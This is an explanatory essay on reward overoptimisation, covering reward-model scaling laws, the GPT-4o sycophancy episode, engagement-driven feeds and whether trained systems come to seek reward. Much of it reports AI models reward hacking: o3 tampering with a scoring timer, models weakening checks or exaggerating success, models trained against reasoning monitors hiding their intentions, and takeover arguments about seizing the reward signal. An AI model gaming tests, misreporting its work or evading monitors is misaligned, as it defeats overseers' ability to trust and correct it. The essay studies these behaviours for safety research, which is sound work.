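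Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted those results well, which is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it. But the distance d is useful mainly for comparing runs of the same method. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n selection did for a similar change in reward, and it eventually reached a higher gold score.

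Reward models held up better under optimisation when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at about the same distance.

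Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal failure. For instance, longer answers may be better within the range of the training data, so a reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and optimisation then produces answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments. Bell-shaped noise alone would not explain the fall, because selecting on a score with such noise still improves the expected result.

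The experiment leaves out human judges' mistakes, because the gold model's judgements are correct by definition. The curves therefore show only the gap between a reward model and its labels.

### What later experiments added

Some developers now skip the reward model and train a policy directly on comparisons between answers, but this doesn't avoid the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's preferences between answers as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods too. Its typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. They also found that correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between distance and quality but did not prevent the decline, and may have made the problem worse. So length was probably only one of the features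 the training overvalued.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence a developer allows, and σ the standard deviation of the gold reward among possible answers. Let p be the share of all answers that are relevant to a particular prompt. If gold rewards follow a bell curve, the average gain can't exceed

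σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. The K comes from the limit on how far the policy can move. The other quantity comes from the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest.

Suppose p is 0.01 and a developer has 30,000 comparisons. The second quantity is then about 6.4, so increasing the KL divergence, K, beyond 6.4 can't raise the ceiling above 3.6σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the useful limit on K rises to 8.7 and the ceiling to 4.2σ, so ten times as much data raises the ceiling by only 17 per cent. The formula also helps explain why gold scores in the earlier experiments first rose roughly in line with d, the square root of K.

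Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among as many as 8,192 answers. The best gold score rose in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and this formula accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in every setting. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. The tests involved no human judges and did not train a policy. The theory gives a limit on the benefit but does not predict how fast quality falls beyond it.

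A small error in a reward can spread from one model to others. According to Rogero, OpenAI created a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models that OpenAI trained with it began to mention these creatures. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train further models, and the habit spread to those models as well. The goblins were harmless and easy to spot, but a slight preference for flattery is much harder to notice.

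### When users' approval becomes the reward

ChatGPT's users can give each answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, partly on this feedback. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

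OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. User feedback is often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in this update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed the model's memory and added newer data, so the episode doesn't show how much of the effect came from user feedback.

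OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the users' response. That response was very close to the proxy the company had just trained the model to raise, so it would not reveal whether users liked the model because it flattered them.

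A stand-in reward can also fail because it is measured too soon. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up can record that someone feels encouraged to quit a job, but not whether they regret it six months later. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. The second promise may be more important because it commits OpenAI to weighing evidence that nobody has turned into a score.

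### Why minutes of use are a poor guide to what people want

Social media companies can measure how long people use an app much more easily than whether they are glad they did. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment in which the researchers paid people to use social media less for three weeks in 2020. The 2,000 participants were American adults who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

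A randomly chosen group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a fall of 39 per cent. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had made it easier to keep using them less, which is the habit formation that Becker and Murphy's theory describes.

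The researchers also gave some participants, again chosen at random, a tool for setting daily time limits that they usually couldn't override immediately. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks, which counts against rational addiction.

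Another result counts against that theory and suggests that people can understand a habit and still ignore it when they use their phones. Participants correctly predicted that the payments would leave them with a weaker habit. But in the three weeks before the payments began, when they already knew about them, they cut their use by only 12 per cent as much as they would have if they had acted on that prediction. Smokers, by contrast, responded in advance when they heard about a coming tax.

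Allcott and colleagues estimate that, without self-control problems, participants would have used the apps for 48 minutes a day less, or 31 per cent. This is more than the 22 minutes they saved with time limits because overuse is habit-forming, so it leads to more use. If every extra minute of habitual use leads to another 0.54 minutes, for example, an initial 22 minutes grows to 22/(1 − 0.54), or about 48. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

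A company that rewards minutes of use treats those 48 minutes as a success. Suppose it can arrange a feed in two ways. With the first, a person watches for 20 minutes, as they would have chosen in advance. With the second, the same person watches for 35 minutes but would have chosen only 15. The second feed scores higher on the company's measure, although it serves the person's plans less well. The extra viewing also strengthens the habit, so the person watches more the next day whichever feed the company shows.

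Testing many feeds can make this worse. The time people spend on a feed is the time they would have planned to spend plus the time they would not. Suppose these two amounts vary independently across feeds, each following a bell curve, and unplanned time has three times the variance of planned time. If the company picks the feed people spend the most time on, then on average three quarters of that feed's lead over an average feed will be unplanned time, by the same formula as for a noisy proxy. This can happen even if the company doesn't intend it or know anything about temptation.

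The signal is also easiest to collect at the moment of temptation. In Ainslie's terms, a click records a temporary preference, while the person's longer-lasting goal may show up only when they set a time limit or delete the app. Because people can want something without liking it, they may keep watching videos they no longer enjoy, and a system trained on viewing time would learn to supply those videos.

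The experiment did not test this mechanism, because the researchers changed people's incentives but not the apps. Some of the overuse might have occurred without any optimisation, since people also overeat and put off exercise. To show proxy failure in the full sense, someone would have to compare feeds trained on different rewards and find that training on viewing time widened the gap between what people do and what they would choose. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) does, however, report that a US court found Meta and Google liable in March 2026 for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

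People can overuse a product and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year for American users of social media, but cite estimates that a single platform can provide benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. The payments improved participants' overall wellbeing only slightly, mainly through better concentration, with no clear effect on happiness or depression. The effect of self-control problems varied widely, adding less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

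### Cheating on automatically scored tasks

Developers also train language models on tasks that a computer can score, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave such tasks to OpenAI's o3 model and described the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and tampered with the timer so that the work appeared to take almost no time.

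METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and on one of these o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating was easier on RE-Bench because o3 could read the entire scoring program, although the tasks may also have been harder. Part of the difference might come from how METR searched for cheating. On RE-Bench, its staff read every run of the tasks on which they had found high-scoring cheats, whereas on HCAST they relied on another AI model to pick out suspicious runs.

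Unlike the program that steered the boat in the lagoon, which had no concept of what a race is for, language models can usually describe what a user wants. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast calculation followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently said that its actions were acceptable. Ignorance of the user's intentions is thus an unlikely explanation for the cheating on the calculation task, but the answers don't show why o3 cheats or whether it seeks reward for its own sake. METR's tests give the model no reward, so its behaviour there more likely reflects habits that earned reward during training.

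Human programmers who took the same tests earned more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. This comparison slightly understates how much people cheated, because they had simpler ways to do it, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

More recent models cheat too. Rogero reports that METR saw Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, attempt to cheat in about 80 per cent of runs on an early version of one set of programming tasks. The software company Cursor used an AI model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark. The reviewer judged that 63 per cent of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer. Both figures come from tests with particular weaknesses, so they don't measure how often the models cheat in ordinary use. Transluce, a research organisation, examined real programming sessions, found many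 in which the AI system exaggerated its success or weakened a check on its work, and classed nearly 2 per cent of the sessions as severe.

More capable models don't always cheat more. Rogero describes three studies. Two found more cheating among more capable models, though one developer's models were an exception in each, and the third found less. A more capable model can find more loopholes, but it needs them less when it can solve the problem honestly. This explanation fits several studies in which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes began to cheat on harder versions.

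In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining in was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Learning to cheat in training may also have wider effects. According to Rogero's summary of a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. If that result holds for other models, developers can't treat cheating on programming tests as harmless. Sabotaging safety research also falls outside proxy failure as defined here, because it doesn't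 raise a model's score on a programming test.

### When nobody can tell how capable a model is

Researchers use test scores as a proxy for ability, so a model that cheats can make that proxy fail too. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR uses over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

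In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
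| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible, while counting it as a success credits the model for work it did not do. Excluding these attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement.

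METR had other evidence, including test results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says the review did not change its conclusions, but it also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

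### Remedies and how they fared

The easiest remedy is to tell a model not to cheat. METR tried this with o3 on a task in which the model had often cheated, running each version of the instructions 20 times.

| Addition to the instructions | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
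| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The results will help researchers who work on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

With so few runs, the differences could easily be due to chance. Some of the instructions may have helped a little, but none came close to solving the problem. One reason may be that training on scores had rewarded cheating many times, and the score did not depend on obeying such instructions.

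For reward models, developers have tried a KL penalty, which Kwa and colleagues proved can fail when rewards have a heavy tail. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given distance but brought no measurable gain in the gold score. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the exact settings. They also calculated that collecting fresh human judgements and training a new reward model k times during training would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k, if each round works as well as the first. Four rounds would therefore add about 1.4 × β × d. They did not test this, and new judgements can't correct a mistake that the judges keep making.

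Another option is to train several reward models and distrust any answer on which they disagree. This should work when their errors differ, since an answer that one model scores too highly may not get a high score from the others. But reward models trained on similar data can make the same errors. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such methods reduced the harm from too much optimisation. The title of one of those studies says that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

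Developers can also use a second AI model to look for cheating and lower the reward when it finds some, but this requires a good detector. When METR compared two methods on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI monitor found four cases of cheating and a search for unusually high scores found three. The methods had only two cases in common, so each missed cheating that the other caught. Detection works better when people can read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR wrote instructions for a classifier, which OpenAI ran on o3's reasoning in 2,752 past queries. METR's staff confirmed that the highest-scoring examples contained plans to cheat.

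A cheating detector becomes a proxy for honesty once developers train on its verdicts. A model can then earn reward either by not cheating or by cheating in ways the detector misses. Rogero describes an OpenAI experiment in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat. METR therefore suggests using the detector to find loopholes, then repairing the scoring program without punishing the model. Several studies that Rogero cites found that repairs reduce cheating, but repairs are never complete. When developers at Alibaba blocked one route to the answers on GitHub, their models looked for other commands to get round the block.

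In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the scoring program is allowed. The model may still cheat, but it is then following instructions, so the training doesn't reward it for disobedience. According to Rogero's summary of Anthropic's study, this limited the spread from cheating to other bad behaviour better than human feedback had. Researchers don't fully understand why. Later work found that the bad behaviour can remain hidden and return in response to particular cues, and Anthropic recommends the method only in combination with others. The method doesn't remove the cheating itself, so developers still have to repair the scoring program.

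A fall in detected cheating is hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because that suggested OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model shows much less misbehaviour, its training may have made it more honest or merely better at avoiding detection. METR says that outside testers can't tell which with the access they usually get before a release, and that they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

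## Whether a trained system comes to seek the reward itself

An AI system that cheats on a scored task may be seeking the reward, or it may be repeating habits that earned reward during training. The behaviour can look the same, but a system that seeks reward has an obvious reason to take control of whatever supplies it. People who discuss this risk often run three claims together:

- Training favours behaviour that scores well.
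- The trained system aims at reward.
- The system would seize the source of the reward if it could.

The claim about training holds for any reinforcement learning that works, while the claim about aims concerns the policy that training produces. The AI researcher Alex Turner suggests that a system aims at reward if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot rewarded according to its dirt count would meet this standard if it reliably preferred a rising count to a clean floor.

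Seizing the source of reward, as the robot does when it rewrites the memory cell that stores its reward, goes a step beyond seeking reward. A system that sought reward would still need the opportunity to seize the source and some prospect of success. A system that did not seek reward might seize the source anyway, to stop its developers from using reward to change its goals. So evidence that a system seeks reward is not automatically evidence that it would seize the source, or vice versa.

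### An agent that can edit what it observes

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world. The box runs any program the agent writes for it, so the agent can replace the observations it would have received from the world. The agents are idealised in that they have unlimited computing power and weigh every possible environment that fits their observations.

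One of them seeks reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 that forms part of what it observes. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P, because the agent can set its reward to 1 if the box is there. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent assumes perfect rewards in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

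P > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, this happens once the agent is about 67 per cent sure that the box exists. If r is 0.9, it happens at about 91 per cent.

Ring and Orseau also consider an agent with a specific goal, which it recognises only through its observations. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If actually reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the right observations takes three, the agent will fake them once P exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or just under 1 per cent. An agent that tries to predict its observations will use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason not to use the box constantly, since it learns nothing new about the world from observations it created itself.

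Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's rats, at least for an agent that learns from reward. But Ring and Orseau define this agent's utility as its reward, so their argument supports the claim that an agent that aims at reward would take over the reward signal. It doesn't establish whether training produces such an agent.

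### The number on the box and the number in the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give a reason an agent might come to aim at reward. Suppose a box displays a number that reports how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent has to work out whether it is being rewarded for the number on the box or for the number the camera reads. During normal operation the two numbers are identical, so every observation fits both hypotheses.

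The agent can tell the two hypotheses apart by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.5 and the agent still receives a reward of 1, it has refuted the hypothesis about the box. No experiment can refute the hypothesis about the camera, because the reward always matches what the camera sees. Similarly, an agent that receives a large reward when people are satisfied may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them.

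Suppose, for illustration, that the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent and that ordinary work earns 0.5 per step. A test takes one step away from work, so the agent loses about 0.5 in expected reward. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can earn 1 instead of 0.5 on each later step, so the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 per step. The test is therefore worthwhile if the agent is planning for more than about 100 steps. A shorter horizon would remove the incentive to test. Cohen and colleagues examine this kind of short-sightedness as one of several remedies, though they have concerns about all of them.

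The full argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent can think of hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person can.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that the signal itself is the goal.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little, whichever of them is true.
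5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

The assumptions about hypotheses, planning, bias and cost lead to an agent that tests its reward and then pursues the signal. The assumptions about achievement and opponents are meant to show that it could take control of the signal despite people's efforts to stop it. According to a popular account in The Decoder, this would be dangerous because the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, so it would compete with people for all the energy on Earth. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen assigns a probability to each assumption and argues that the overall risk of such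 a catastrophe exceeds 35 per cent.

A critic can accept the point about the camera and still doubt the conclusion. Cohen and colleagues' agent starts out uncertain about its goal and treats reward as evidence of what the goal is. A policy trained by trial and error may not reason about its goal at all. It may only have acquired tendencies to act in certain ways, which would determine whether it ever picked up the sheet of paper.

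### Why a system might guard against counterfeit utility

Omohundro thinks most capable systems would protect their measure of success. His 2008 *AGI-08 Talk* describes a chess-playing robot with a register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility function is the number in the register, it can skip the chess and increase the number directly, which he compares to a rat pressing a lever or an alcoholic taking a drink. If the function is instead the number of games actually won, increasing the number in the register has no value to the robot.

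In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) extends this to the claim that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility measurements from corruption. A false reading is counterfeit utility because it records success that hasn't occurred. A robot that cares about winning games has a practical reason to keep an accurate count of its wins, because a wrong count would lead it to choose worse strategies.

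Omohundro illustrates the danger with a rule in Eurisko that claimed credit for other rules' successes. Yampolskiy quotes Douglas Lenat, who wrote the program, on another failure, in which Eurisko changed its own standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, then met the new standard by doing nothing for the rest of the night. Lenat solved these problems by putting the code that judged success where Eurisko couldn't modify it. Eurisko therefore shows how a system can counterfeit utility, but it didn't guard itself against doing so. Omohundro's prediction that systems will guard themselves applies to those that can foresee what a change to themselves would do.

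Hibbard similarly explains that he avoids methamphetamine because he can predict that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, both of which he values now. An agent with goals defined over its model of the world could refuse the delusion box for the same reason. This would require an accurate model, but Hibbard replies that an inaccurate one causes simpler disasters first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

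Hibbard and Omohundro begin with an agent that already has a goal about the world. Developers who train a system on reward can't write such a goal into it directly. They send a signal and hope the system acquires the goal behind it. Cohen and colleagues see the ambiguity in this step. Yampolskiy also considers wireheading an unsolved problem for highly capable systems, despite the common view that such systems would choose not to wirehead.

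### Reward as what shapes a policy

Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever processes in a system led to it, and that people had misunderstood it as specifying what the system should want. Suppose a developer presses a button to give a robot reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The processes at work just before each press are probably about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. If the robot later learns that the button causes reward, it has no tendency to seek button presses, because no earlier press strengthened such a tendency.

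A simple algorithm called REINFORCE shows the mechanism. After the policy takes action a in situation s, and later receives total reward G, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters by

learning rate × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of the action in that situation, and ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. A larger G produces a larger change. An action that the policy has never tried does not appear in the formula, however much reward it would bring.

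Turner contrasts this with *value iteration*, a method that calculates the value of every situation from a complete description of the environment. Suppose cocaine is available on the other side of the world, 100 steps away, and brings a reward of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth 1,000 × 0.99^100, or about 366, to someone who has never left home. A lifetime of ordinary rewards of 1 per step is worth only 100. A person who followed value iteration would therefore cross the world to take cocaine. Turner points out that real learners don't calculate values this way. Mathematical guarantees that a trial-and-error learner will find the best policy typically assume that it keeps trying every action, and a robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself. So a learner need not try cocaine just because it would be rewarding.

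Turner argues that training selects for high reward and equally for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a red object, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as getting reward. Turner is answering the common objection that selecting for high reward must produce systems that seek it. Evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care mainly about that.

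Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, thinks this reply works only if reward and task success go together almost perfectly in training. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's training tasks have faulty tests that reject correct programs. A model that aims to pass the tests can earn reward on every task, while one that aims to write correct programs loses 5 per cent of it. Training then favours the first model. This objection is serious, given how many loopholes models have found. But a model could also learn separate tricks for particular faulty tests without aiming for reward in general.

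Turner later clarified that his argument covers only "model-free" policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). These adjust a policy directly, whereas "model-based" methods plan by predicting the results of actions. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum discussion, Seth Herd argues that people plan with a model when they make important decisions, so Turner's argument doesn't apply to those decisions. He expects the AI systems that matter most for safety to pursue reward even more than people do, unless developers build them very carefully.

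Another contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* thinks the claim can fail even for model-free methods, because of *meta-learning*, in which a system learns how to learn. For example, a developer might train a policy on thousands of games in which a different lever gives the reward each time. Memorising one lever won't work, so the policy has to try several and repeat whichever gives the reward. A policy that does this acts very much as though it sought reward, so the variety of training tasks matters as well as the algorithm.

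Turner has become less sceptical that a trained system could come to seek the reward itself. He had assumed that a system would develop other goals before it learned about reward, as children come to love their friends long before they hear of dopamine. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already has some tendency to reason about what will score well, training can strengthen it. Turner still predicts that ordinary training alone will not produce a system that reliably puts reward ahead of the task.

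### Judging a drug before and after trying it

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI systems with brain-like learning, takes a position between these views. Early in training, reward usually comes with completing the task, so the learner may come to want the completed task, the reward, or both. Byrnes thinks it is generally hard to predict which. If the learner ends up wanting mostly the task and understands its own situation, a plan to take control of the reward will look bad by its current values, because it can foresee that getting so much reward would change what it wants.

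Byrnes compares this to someone who wants people to eat lots of raspberries. That person has a reason to avoid a highly addictive drug, since it might make them stop caring about raspberries. But that reason protects them only until they try it. If they take the drug by accident or under pressure, it can change their values, and they will judge the next dose by the new ones. This account fits human addiction better than a theory in which people seek whatever would reward them most, since millions of people know that heroin is intensely pleasurable and never look for it.

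Early exploration therefore matters a great deal in AI training. Suppose a learner that acts partly at random reaches its reward source by accident once in 10 million steps on average. A training run of one million steps has about a 10 per cent chance of including such an accident, and a run of 100 million steps will almost certainly include one. Each accident makes the next more likely. Turner therefore advises developers to keep the reward button out of reach until the system can foresee the effects of pressing it, much as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby.

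This advice is harder to apply to language models, which have no single button. A model that exploits a faulty test receives some reward without doing the task, and this may happen thousands of times before anyone notices. Even if Byrnes is right, the values a system protects may not be good. A learner that refuses a drug because it would change its goals might refuse its developers' corrections for the same reason.

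The timing of learning also matters. Byrnes has in mind a learner whose values change as it acts, as a person's do. Many AI systems learn only after an *episode* (a set of actions that share a reward) has ended. Such a system, if it wanted people to eat raspberries, might deliberately score as highly as possible so that training would preserve that goal in later versions. It would look exactly like a system that sought reward for its own sake, although it sought reward only to protect its goal.

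### Drugs impair people, but reward can improve a system

Participants in the forum debate have also pointed out a difference between addiction and training on reward that makes the analogy look too reassuring. Heavy drug use limits the harm a user can do, as Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner noted, but training on reward usually makes an AI system more capable. A system that came to seek reward could therefore get better at obtaining it as training continued.

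Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent can change its reward without changing its other observations, so it still sees the world and can reason about it. Their agents that seek a goal or accurate predictions have to replace real observations with false ones, which Ring and Orseau consider closer to human drug use.

In a second version of their model, the environment can also rewrite the agent's program. An agent with a delusion box can give itself the maximum reward for as long as its program survives, so its best policy is to keep its program intact. In the simple case they analyse, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. This differs from severe addiction, in which a person may neglect food and safety.

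However, reward improves a system only while the reward depends on performance. Many training methods compare each reward with the average and strengthen the actions that scored above it. If a system fixed its own reward at the maximum, every action would score the same and these methods would have nothing to strengthen. The system would keep its existing skills but gain no more from reward. Yampolskiy mentions a view that such a machine would also stop doing anything useful, so nobody would have a reason to build one. That may be true of a system that plans only a few steps ahead, but Cohen and colleagues' agent plans over the long term and would still have a reason to protect the camera.

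The contrast with people also comes partly from drugs rather than from reward signals. Much of the damage in human addiction comes from the drug's price, its illegality and its effects besides reward. Olds's rats could still learn mazes to get electrical stimulation of their brains. An electrode is a better comparison than heroin for an AI system that controls its own reward, and this comparison gives less reason to expect that the system would be too impaired to do harm.

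### Seeking whatever training selects for

Training might also lead a system to seek something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls a system a *fitness-seeker* if it aims to be selected by training, or aims at something closely tied to being selected. The table compares three kinds of fitness-seeker with two other possibilities.

| Type of system | What it seeks | Would it give up reward now to be used later? |
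|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | The reward for the current episode | No |
| Return-seeker | The rewards that follow one action and decide how strongly training reinforces it | No |
| Influence-seeker | To be the system that people go on to use | Yes |
| Schemer | A further goal that it can pursue once people are using it | Yes |
| Collection of habits | Nothing in general | It has no consistent preference |

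Suppose that at the third step of an episode, a system can falsify the record of the first step, which raises the first step's reward by 5 but lowers the third step's by 1. A reward-seeker would falsify the record because the episode's total reward would rise by 4, but a return-seeker would not, because training reinforces the third action according to the rewards that follow it, which would fall by 1. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode, in which case the two kinds of system behave identically.

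Redwood Research considers fitness-seeking plausible because a single simple aim works on every training task, so every task can strengthen it. A schemer must also reason about why a good score serves its further goal, and that reasoning might disappear if it never affects the schemer's behaviour in training. But it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, because the argument depends on what kinds of aims neural networks learn most easily, and nobody knows enough to predict that.

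A later post, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, claims that the misbehaviour of current systems increasingly looks like somewhat incoherent fitness-seeking. Its examples include writing the expected test answers into a program, training on test data and playing down problems. The post describes its analysis as inherently speculative. Turner classifies this sort of behaviour differently. For Turner, a model that writes in the expected answers has found an unintended way to produce the output that scores well, which doesn't show that it cares about the score.

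The two interpretations lead to different predictions about what happens when the scoring changes. A model with a set of learned tricks should adapt slowly, because it has to learn new ones. Redwood Research expects a fitness-seeker to adapt after very little training, or even after reading a description of the new scoring rule if it trusts the description.

### What the experiments show about motive

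In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a language model can act on beliefs about reward. They trained a model on invented documents describing biases in the reward models that developers use, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about. Previously rewarded habits can't fully explain this, because the model had never practised those behaviours. But the researchers set out to give the model the aim of exploiting these biases, so the result shows that a model can have such an aim, not that ordinary training produces it.

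Tampering with the reward directly seems to be much rarer. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, researchers gave a model a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. The last task allowed the model to edit its own reward function, and it did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as support for his view. The result does count against a strong, general drive to control reward in that model, but a model can aim at reward without tampering, by choosing whatever it predicts will score best.

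Much simpler systems sometimes take over their own reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents with PPO on a reward modelled on satiation, the feeling of having had enough. The total reward an agent could get from this signal had a strict upper limit. In both tasks tested, the agents still relieved their needs directly and ended the episode without solving the task, although solving it was the optimal policy at every setting checked.

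This result is a problem for both sides. The agents wireheaded under one of the algorithms that Turner's argument covers, so the argument can't rule out wireheading where the shortcut is easy to find. But they learned an easy behaviour that earned a fairly high reward rather than the optimal policy, so they weren't maximising reward either. The study also bears on Redwood Research's proposal to give fitness-seekers most of what they want, which Redwood thinks would take few resources and might leave them free to do honest work. The satiated agents did no further work, but they were far simpler than a language model and had satisfied themselves without a developer's help.

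Behaviour is also hard to interpret when a model scores its own work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) considers this situation. Suppose a model's own grades serve as its reward, and it gives itself 9 out of 10 for every summary. Training will strengthen generous grading whether or not the model has learned that grades lead to reward. This is wireheading in the sense that the measurement is corrupted, even if the model does not seek reward. The remedy in either case is to keep the reward out of the model's control.

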